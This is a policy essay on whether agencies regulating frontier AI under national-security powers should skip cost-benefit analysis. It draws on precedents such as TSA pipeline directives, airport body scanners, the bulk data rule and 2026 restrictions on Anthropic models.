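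The department concluded that the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act did not apply, because every provision of the rule addressed a national emergency that the President had declared. This security exemption relieved it of the Act's duty to analyse costs, but it did a similar analysis under Executive Order 12866.

This rule also took about ten months. The department asked for early comments on February 28, 2024, the day President Biden ordered the programme. *DOJ proposal to limit transfers of sensitive bulk data* (Baksh, 2024) reported that OIRA received the proposal on June 4. The department issued it 136 days later, on October 18. It received 75 comments by the November 29 deadline, some of them from foreign governments, and issued the final rule 27 days after the deadline, which left little time to reconsider the policy.

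The restrictions have applied since April 8, 2025, and audit duties and some reporting duties began that October. The programme has continued under President Trump, and in May 2026 its page still described the restrictions as in effect.

### Pipelines: directives first, analysis later

In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for the security of pipelines as well as airports. It issued its first cybersecurity directive to pipeline operators about three weeks later, and a more demanding one in July. It did not take public comments or publish a cost-benefit analysis beforehand.

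TSA could do this because of a law that Congress passed two months after September 11. When TSA decides it must act immediately to protect transportation, it can issue a directive without notice or comment, regardless of any other law or executive order, "including an executive order requiring a cost-benefit analysis". A directive lasts no more than 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it. For ordinary rules, the same law requires TSA to consider whether the costs are excessive for the security gained, but TSA can skip estimating the lives saved if that isn't feasible. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

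The directives brought quick action, but operators complained that some of the detailed technical instructions in the July 2021 version suited office computers better than the older machines that control pumps and valves. In July 2022 TSA replaced many of the instructions with security goals and let each operator propose its own way to meet them. Public comments might have revealed the problem a year earlier, although operators would have spent some of that year without any binding requirements.

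TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, about three and a half years after the attack. The proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), would impose cybersecurity duties on pipelines and railways, and TSA prepared an economic analysis for it. When TSA sought approval for the related forms, it explained that the rule would turn the directives' requirements into regulations, add others, and reorganise them to match the government's general cybersecurity goals.

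The proposed permanent rule would also reach more companies. TSA expects about 100 respondents a year to the paperwork for its main series of pipeline directives, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. It expected the permanent rule to affect nearly 300 organisations, which Salminen and Martin's *TSA rule would require cyber risk management* lists as 115 pipeline facilities, 73 freight railways, 71 bus operators and 34 public transport systems. TSA gave them 90 days to comment and asked for ideas on reducing the burden. Under the directives, operators had to comply before they could argue about the costs.

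The analysis was not the only cause of the delay. The connected vehicles and bulk data rules needed the same steps, and each took less than a year. TSA had less reason to hurry because it could keep renewing the directives. An AI agency with emergency powers might likewise govern for years through measures meant to be temporary.

Comments closed on February 5, 2025, five days after President Trump issued the ten-for-one order. To finish the rule, TSA would have to find ten existing rules to repeal or obtain an exemption, and the homeland security exemption would be hard to claim because TSA took public comment for three months. TSA does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. It has asked for another three-year clearance for the paperwork under the directives, which suggests it expects to keep using them.

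### Are the analyses a formality?

Critics of homeland security spending argue that agencies often decide first and analyse afterwards. Their best example is TSA's use of body scanners at airports. When a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, TSA had 40 scanners at 19 airports and used them mainly for secondary checks. It then began to install them as the main way to screen passengers. Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems* reports that GAO found the Department of Homeland Security was installing the scanners before completing a cost-benefit analysis. GAO also found it unclear whether a scanner would have detected the bomb.

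TSA proposed a rule on the scanners in March 2013, after a court told it to take public comments. By then it had bought and installed many of the machines. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, called the impact analysis an attempt to justify a choice TSA had already made. The centre's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013) gave the analysis two points out of five for its treatment of alternatives, two for costs and three for benefits.

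The public also lacked some of the evidence. TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011) included a classified study of the risk the scanners were meant to reduce. The government didn't declassify the study until April 2024, eight years after TSA issued the final rule.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have made the most detailed case against these practices. In a 2011 study, they estimated that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year. Using that figure, the likely losses from an attack and the share of attacks the scanners would stop, they calculated that terrorists would have to attempt, on average, more than one attack every two years from American airports for the scanners to be worth their cost. They thought that rate far too high to be realistic. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*,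 the libertarian Cato Institute's comment on TSA's proposal, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) also objected that the agency had not accounted for lost privacy.

One objection to Mueller and Stewart is that the number of attempted attacks is a poor guide to the threat, because good screening discourages people from trying. This is a fair point about scanners, but an agency could use it to defend any security measure, regardless of the results. The argument applies less to AI because some of the feared disasters are accidents, which can't be deterred.

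Mueller and Stewart's own result is a form of break-even analysis. They separated the chance of an attack from the share of attacks that the scanners would stop, which the Department of Homeland Security's REAL ID calculation had combined, and said which values they believed. The method can therefore count against a security measure if the analyst is willing to reject it. Agencies are seldom willing to reject their own proposals, so the method's usefulness as a check depends largely on whether OIRA or outside experts can see and challenge the numbers.

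The critics are right about the bulk data rule's benefits, which the Justice Department described in a way that no evidence could contradict. They are only partly right about the connected vehicles rule. BIS never seriously tested whether the ban was worth having, but it corrected its cost estimates and removed a burdensome duty before anyone had to comply. TSA had much less freedom to change its scanner policy because it had already bought the scanners.

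## What would be lost, and gained, by skipping the analysis?

The national security route could remove several steps at once, and some of them delay a rule more than others. An agency can write a Circular A-4 study while its lawyers draft the rule, so the study takes staff time but doesn't necessarily delay the rule. OIRA's review and the public comment period can take months whether or not the agency writes a study. Many complaints about cost-benefit analysis are actually about OIRA review or public comment.

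### The case for speed

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI licensing agency from OIRA review, from notice and comment, and from the Paperwork Reduction Act. Without an exemption, they expect OIRA's timetable to "drag past any chance to regulate the newest frontier model". They also worry about how long government forms take to approve. The steps they list for one form add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208, apparently leaving out OIRA's own 60-day review. An agency that revised its safety tests whenever developers changed how they built models might need a new approval each time.

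Writing about regulation in general, the law professor Dan Farber explains in *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) that extra analysis takes staff and money away from other rules. It also delays the rule being analyzed, which is a significant loss if that rule would have large net benefits.

Suppose an AI rule would prevent $2 billion more in harm each year than it cost. Issuing it after one OIRA review, without prior public comment, could bring it into force 150 days sooner, which would be worth about $820 million. If the full process would have found a way to save $200 million a year, those savings would take about four years to make up for the delay, and the rule might be out of date by then.

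But if the rule's net benefit were only $50 million a year, the same delay would cost about $20 million, and the saving would repay that in under six weeks. The argument for speed therefore depends on already knowing that the rule is very valuable, which the analysis is supposed to help establish.

An agency can also save time by putting the testing requirement through the full process once and describing in the rule how it would update the list of tests. Or it could set goals and let each developer propose how to meet them, as TSA did for pipelines in 2022. Neither approach would help with a danger that nobody foresaw when the agency wrote the rule.

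### Secret evidence

Some of the best evidence for an AI rule might be classified, which would prevent the agency from publishing its full analysis. The unclassified part would give the cost of engineers and computing time in dollars but describe the threats only vaguely.

Protecting classified information is a good reason to withhold part of an analysis but a weaker reason not to do one, because officials can read classified work even if the public can't. It also doesn't justify withholding the costs to developers, which are rarely secret. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security was able to propose quarterly AI reports while describing foreign threats only in general terms.

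The law professor Robert Knowles argues in *National Security Rulemaking* (2014) that agencies also classify more than they need to, and that this habit and the APA exemption together shield most national security rules from public scrutiny and meaningful judicial review. In the 1990s, for example, officials kept their evidence about foreign encryption products secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether the export controls were achieving much.

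### Costs in dollars, benefits in words

Supporters of a bypass also argue that cost-benefit analysis is biased against rules that prevent rare disasters. Analysts can usually estimate costs from market prices, and the companies that would pay those costs have a strong incentive to supply the figures. The benefits are harder to estimate because preventing a disaster has no market price, and often nobody knows how much a rule would reduce the risk.

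In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because it had decided to regulate mercury pollution from power plants before considering costs. The EPA's limits cost $9.6 billion. The only mercury-related benefit it put in dollars was avoided harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant, worth about $5 million. It described many other harms, including heart disease and memory loss, without giving them a dollar value. Justice Scalia also called it irrational to spend "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, think the rule failed because of the missing figures.

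The Court relied on the words "appropriate and necessary" in the Clean Air Act, not on Executive Order 12866. An AI statute with similar wording might therefore require an agency to consider costs even if the agency were exempt from OIRA review and Circular A-4.

Masur and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, examined all 106 major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies had quantified all the costs and benefits for only two of them.

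| What the agency put into numbers | Rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

More recent rules have the same problem. Of 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in fiscal year 2023, 36.7 percent "did not quantify either costs or benefits", according to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026).

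These figures partly undermine the charge of bias. Agencies issued 36 rules without putting any number on the benefits, so a missing number doesn't automatically stop a rule. But those rules cost an average of about $150 million each, compared with about $750 million for the 48 rules that had some figures for both costs and benefits. Among the rules without benefit figures, the two most expensive carried out the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Without such figures, an agency may therefore find a cheap AI reporting rule much easier to defend than an expensive testing rule.

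The sample also leaves out every rule that an agency abandoned. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Masur and Posner that people used to accuse the commission of biasing its analysis against new safety rules by counting only their effects on health. If agencies often drop rules because they can't price the benefits, a study of published rules won't show it.

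### An oil spill and a better guess

The closest parallel to an AI catastrophe in Masur and Posner's sample is a 2010 rule on deepwater drilling, which the Interior Department issued after the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The department counted 4,123 deepwater wells and one catastrophic spill, so it put the chance of such a spill at 1 in 4,123 for each new well. It said it lacked the data to estimate how much its safety measures would lower that chance, and it didn't estimate the benefit of avoiding a spill.

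The benefits could have been roughly estimated. By February 2013 the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion. Multiplying that by the department's probability of 1 in 4,123 gives an expected loss of about $10 million per well, so measures that halved the risk would be worth about $5 million per well. Masur and Posner also criticise the department for calculating that probability without accounting for how long each well had been operating or how the wells differed.

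They conclude that agencies should do more analysis in such cases. A regulator who lacks data should state a best guess, explain it, and revise it as evidence comes in. They imagine a workplace safety official who suspects that a new chemical causes cancer but has no study showing it. The official guesses that 100 workers will be exposed and that each has a 1 percent chance of dying from it. At $6 million per life, protecting them is worth $6 million, plus a little for preventing the headaches the chemical causes. Masks for all the workers would cost $1 million. An economist who counted the benefit as zero for lack of a study would be making a less reasonable guess than the official.

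Masur and Posner accept that officials could choose guesses to justify rules they already wanted. But they argue that officials rely on guesses anyway, and that writing the guesses down lets others judge later how reliable the officials were.

That reply works less well for AI catastrophes, because evidence about them accumulates slowly. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing none in five years would be 99.5 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.01 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 99.95 percent. An agency would learn almost nothing from five quiet years about which guess was right. It would learn more from things it could observe more often, such as how many models fail a weapons test, how often someone defeats a model's safeguards, and how much developers spend on testing. If it stated its guesses in those terms, it could find out within a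 year or two that some of them were wrong.

### What skipping the analysis would lose

An agency that doesn't compare alternatives may miss a cheaper one. Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives the example of a Food and Drug Administration rule on animal food safety. Most of the evidence of harm to people concerned salmonella from pets, but the agency applied the rule to livestock feed as well. It could have covered only pet food, which would have affected far fewer businesses, or encouraged people to wash their hands after feeding their animals. In its first analysis, the agency didn't try to estimate the benefits or say where they came from. An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake by requiring every test for every large model when most of the danger came from a few abilities.

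Without an official cost estimate, the public would have to rely on figures from interested parties, as happened with encryption, where industry groups supplied the best-known numbers. AI developers would have the same incentive to exaggerate the cost of tests, and supporters of the tests would have no neutral figure to cite.

Outsiders would also have fewer chances to correct mistakes. Carmakers persuaded BIS to raise its cost estimates for the connected vehicles rule and to drop a burdensome filing requirement. Courts can also find mistakes. Donohue cites *Latif v. Holder* (2014), in which a federal judge in Oregon held that the government's procedure for challenging placement on the No Fly List violated the APA. The government then changed the procedure. An agency that skipped only the cost-benefit study would keep both checks, while one acting under ECRA could also avoid public comment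 and most lawsuits.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holds back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. A cost-benefit analysis wouldn't prevent this by itself, since a biased agency could write a biased analysis. General rules, published criteria and access to courts would do more. But an analysis of who would gain and lose would give reporters and rival companies something to check.

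Knowles objects in particular to the practice of letting agencies invoke the APA's security exemption after being sued, instead of when they issue the rule. An agency then doesn't have to decide openly, in advance, that the public should have no say. Knowles traces the exemption to the Second World War and fears of totalitarian states. He thinks it suits the present poorly because foreign and domestic matters now overlap so much that agencies could describe many ordinary rules as national security measures. His later article, *Delegating National Security*, raises a similar concern about the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give agencies. It argues that a national security exception would defeat the doctrine's purpose of protecting individual liberty and the separation of powers.

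Rules made without analysis may also be easier to reverse. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency hadn't adequately justified it. Under that decision, a court can strike down a rule, or a repeal, if the agency's explanation "runs counter to the evidence before the agency". A detailed study therefore makes a rule harder to repeal, because the next administration has to explain why it disagrees with the evidence. A study wouldn't protect a rule under ECRA in this way, because exporters and developers can't use the APA to challenge its repeal.

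A hurried rule may not last until the next administration. Mark and Scher, who favour faster procedures, note that a federal judge blocked the government's COVID-19 mask requirement on public transport because the agency that issued it had misused the good-cause exception.

### The proposal to end the APA exemption

In 1973 the Administrative Conference recommended abolishing the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions, relying on a study by the law professor Arthur Bonfield. In *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA* (1972), Bonfield accepted that procedure shouldn't unduly hamper an agency, but argued that minor inconvenience or expense to the government did not justify excluding the public.

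The Administrative Conference of the United States proposed two narrower protections. An agency could skip public comment on a matter that an executive order specifically required it to keep secret. It could also announce in advance, with reasons, that certain narrow categories of rule met the good-cause standard for skipping comment, and the law would state that this standard included the national interest. Under this proposal, an agency regulating frontier AI could keep a list of dangerous pathogens classified but would have to take comments on the duty to test for them, unless an emergency gave it good cause not to.

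The recommendation predated OIRA and concerned notice and comment, so it wouldn't have required a cost-benefit study. ACUS also pointed out that agencies could already voluntarily take comments on exempt rules, and urged them to do so where appropriate.

### Do impact analyses change rules?

Less is lost by skipping the analysis if agencies usually ignore it, and most of the research suggests that it has a modest effect. In their 2008 review of the evidence, *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock called the relationship between analysis and policy decisions "tenuous". They found "no strong support" for the view that analysis had made a significant general difference (quoted in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*).

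Reviewers at the Mercatus Center read the analyses for 108 rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2012, and scored each from zero to five on whether the agency had used the analysis. For 21 percent of the rules, the analysis appeared to have affected at least one major decision. For 60 percent, the reviewers found no evidence that the agency had used it. Jerry Ellig, who helped create the scoring project, later told a Senate committee that the analyses often seemed to be advocacy documents, written to justify decisions agencies had already made (Ellig 2015).

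These scores probably understate the effect. The reviewers could judge only what agencies had written, and the Mercatus Center acknowledges that agencies may use analyses more often than they report. The sample also excludes ideas that officials dropped after an early draft showed the costs were too high. On the other hand, an agency can claim that an analysis guided a decision it made for political reasons, which would inflate the scores.

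Even a modest effect from analysis can be worthwhile when a rule is expensive. Hahn told the *Washington Post*, in an article that UT News (2008) reproduced, that analysis "certainly does matter in selected instances", and he and Tetlock suggested in a report that it could save billions of dollars at the margins. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year, and one analysis in five leads an agency to make a change that saves a tenth of that cost. The average saving is $10 million a year, which would pay for a large team of economists. At that rate, repaying the $820 million cost of delay in the earlier example would take 82 years. So the analysis seems worth doing if it doesn't delay an urgent rule, but it may not be worth waiting for.

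Analysis can also affect whether a rule survives in court. Ellig (2019) describes a statistical study of whether courts were more likely to overturn rules with poor analyses. Quality seemed to matter only if the agency had explained how it used the analysis in its decisions. An agency that adds an impact analysis as a formality may therefore get little legal protection from it.

### What two AI cases can show

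The Biden administration issued three large security rules in January 2025, and their fates seem to support the argument that analysis protects a rule. The connected vehicles and bulk data rules had full impact analyses and survived the change of president, but the AI Diffusion Rule did not survive, and it had no published dollar estimate of its costs.

Three rules are too few to prove much, and politics is at least as good an explanation. The two rules that survived targeted a few rival states, and the connected vehicles rule relied on an executive order that Trump had signed in 2019. The Diffusion Rule restricted trade with most of the world, including friendly countries whose governments and companies wanted American chips. Trump had also promised to undo Biden's approach to AI. A study that put the Diffusion Rule's cost in the billions might have given its opponents another argument.

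Avoiding public comment didn't make the Diffusion Rule last. BIS issued it quickly, but exporters spent 18 months relying on a promise of non-enforcement before BIS repealed most of the rule.

Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 are better evidence of the speed gained by skipping the analysis. Commerce took two models off the market within hours, which no ordinary rulemaking could have done. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, even a 90-day OIRA review would have taken too long.

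Still, a short comparison of options might have helped. Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and nothing in the public record explains why it couldn't have allowed this from the start. Commerce might also have set Anthropic a deadline for fixing the safeguards. A baseline would have been especially useful because it would have required officials to ask what a foreign spy could already do with other companies' models. Anthropic's later tests suggested that several of those models could find the same software flaws.

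The episode can't show that the restrictions were a mistake, because the government hasn't published its evidence. It also can't show that a cost-benefit study would have prevented them. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions and that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Officials who wanted to punish the company could have ignored an analysis or written one to suit themselves, though an analysis would have given officials acting in good faith a record to defend themselves with.

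### Where critics, supporters and companies stood in 2026

The public argument in 2026 was mostly about whether the government should control model releases at all, and who should set the standards. Some opponents of licensing share a premise with people who want to skip cost-benefit analysis. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that nobody can estimate the risks of a large language model the way regulators estimate the risks of a drug, so a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". He would rely on lawsuits and on companies' interest in protecting their reputations, and points out that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April without a government mandate.

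Lyons also warns that established developers can afford approval more easily than start-ups can, and that companies would make their products more alike to meet the standard. A full impact analysis should count these effects as costs and compare licensing with legal liability, which Lyons prefers. Critics of licensing would therefore have good reason to insist on a Circular A-4 study.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes, because they can't pay for damage far larger than their assets. Lyons's approach is more convincing for harms that happen often enough for courts and companies to learn from them.

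Others accept that the government may need to restrict a model but object to how it has done so. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address these issues.

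*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, calls on Congress to set testing standards and a clear leadership structure. It notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. It also points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for designing the new classified tests, has lost a third of its staff. An agency that short of staff might skip the analysis because it had nobody to write it, and would also struggle to run the tests well.

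AI companies have been more willing to accept government control than Lyons is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. But when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, he called it "bad news". A company can consistently want published rules for the whole industry and dislike a private request about its own product. A large developer may also like licensing because it keeps out competitors, as Lyons suspects.

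In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models on the basis of a "third-party assessment" of their risks. An independent assessment would replace some of the outside checking that an agency loses when it skips public comment. It would cover the model's danger but might not cover what would be lost by blocking it.

### Ways to act first and analyse later

An agency could issue an interim rule immediately and promise a full study by a fixed date. The Administrative Conference recommended that agencies always take comments after issuing an interim rule, respond to them and make any necessary changes (Federal Register, 1995). BIS already does part of this for export controls. The deepwater drilling rule was also an interim rule, and the Interior Department wrote a benefit-cost analysis for it within six months of the spill, though the analysis was poor.

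This would keep the speed of an emergency rule and still give outsiders a chance to correct it. But agencies tend to use late studies to defend what they have already done, which is partly why Ellig chose to grade the analyses of proposed rules. Developers would also have spent money on compliance by then, so keeping the rule would look cheaper than it had at the start. And an agency might never finish the study, as the history of TSA's pipeline directives suggests. The deadline would need a penalty, such as having the rule lapse if the agency hasn't published the study within 18 months.

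Asking for comments early could reduce the problem of late studies. In *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Ellig and Fike suggest that agencies might produce better analyses if they more often invited comments before proposing a major rule and said in advance how they would review the rule's results. An AI agency could ask developers now what different tests cost, before it knows which ones it will need, so that it could write a useful estimate within days in an emergency.

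A rule about today's models may also make little sense in two years. If the rule had an expiry date, the agency would have to justify it again using what it had learned. Masur and Posner cite an earlier proposal for a regulator facing uncertainty to issue a temporary rule, then update its estimates before deciding whether to renew it. Expiry would also limit the damage from a politically motivated restriction. But a useful rule could lapse because officials were busy or Congress was deadlocked, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. A developer might also hold back a dangerous model until the rule expired. Staggered dates, or one short automatic extension, would reduce both risks.

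If the evidence is secret, the agency could write a classified analysis and give it to reviewers with security clearances, who might include OIRA economists, experts from another department and staff of the congressional intelligence committees. Judges already do similar work. Donohue describes a law under which a court can overturn a group's designation as a foreign terrorist organization if neither the public record nor classified information given to the court substantially supports it. Another law requires the government to submit to a special court its procedures for choosing certain surveillance targets.

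Cleared reviewers could ask whether the intelligence supported the rule and whether a narrower measure would work. They would be less likely to notice a mistake about developers' costs, and they might share the security agencies' assumptions. A classified study can also escape criticism for a long time, as the risk study for TSA's body scanners did until 2024. A fixed date for declassifying as much as possible would help, as would including at least one reviewer from outside the security agencies.

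Publishing a short cost summary would be the easiest change, because it wouldn't require a new law or reveal any secrets. In a few pages, the agency could give low and high estimates of what developers would spend, how long releases would be delayed and what sales they might lose. It could also explain why it rejected the main alternatives. BIS's usual count of paperwork hours wouldn't be enough, since it leaves out lost trade. Companies and outside economists could correct the figures within weeks. Publishing a cost figure alone would bring back the imbalance that supporters of a bypass complain about, so the agency should also publish a break-even figure showing how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost.

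All of these changes would depend on the White House's goodwill unless Congress wrote them into a statute. Congress could exempt an AI agency from OIRA review outright, or effectively exempt it by setting a deadline too short for review, as Mark and Scher point out. In return, it could require a public cost summary on the first day and a full study within a year. It could also let developers sue if the agency didn't produce them, which they can't do under Executive Order 12866.

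The wording of the statute would also affect how closely courts examine the analysis. Ellig reports that close scrutiny is more likely when a statute specifies which costs and benefits the agency should consider. Developers would welcome that scrutiny if they thought a rule was too strict. Supporters of strict AI rules might prefer vaguer wording, which would give opponents less to challenge in court.

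Congress could even require a safety rule that failed a cost-benefit test. It did so in a 2010 airline safety law, which led to a rule requiring co-pilots to have much more flying experience. According to Masur and Posner, the Transportation Department estimated the cost at $312.7 million and the benefits at $23 million, and explained that it had no choice under the law. The analysis couldn't stop the rule, but Congress and the public could see the estimated cost of the decision.
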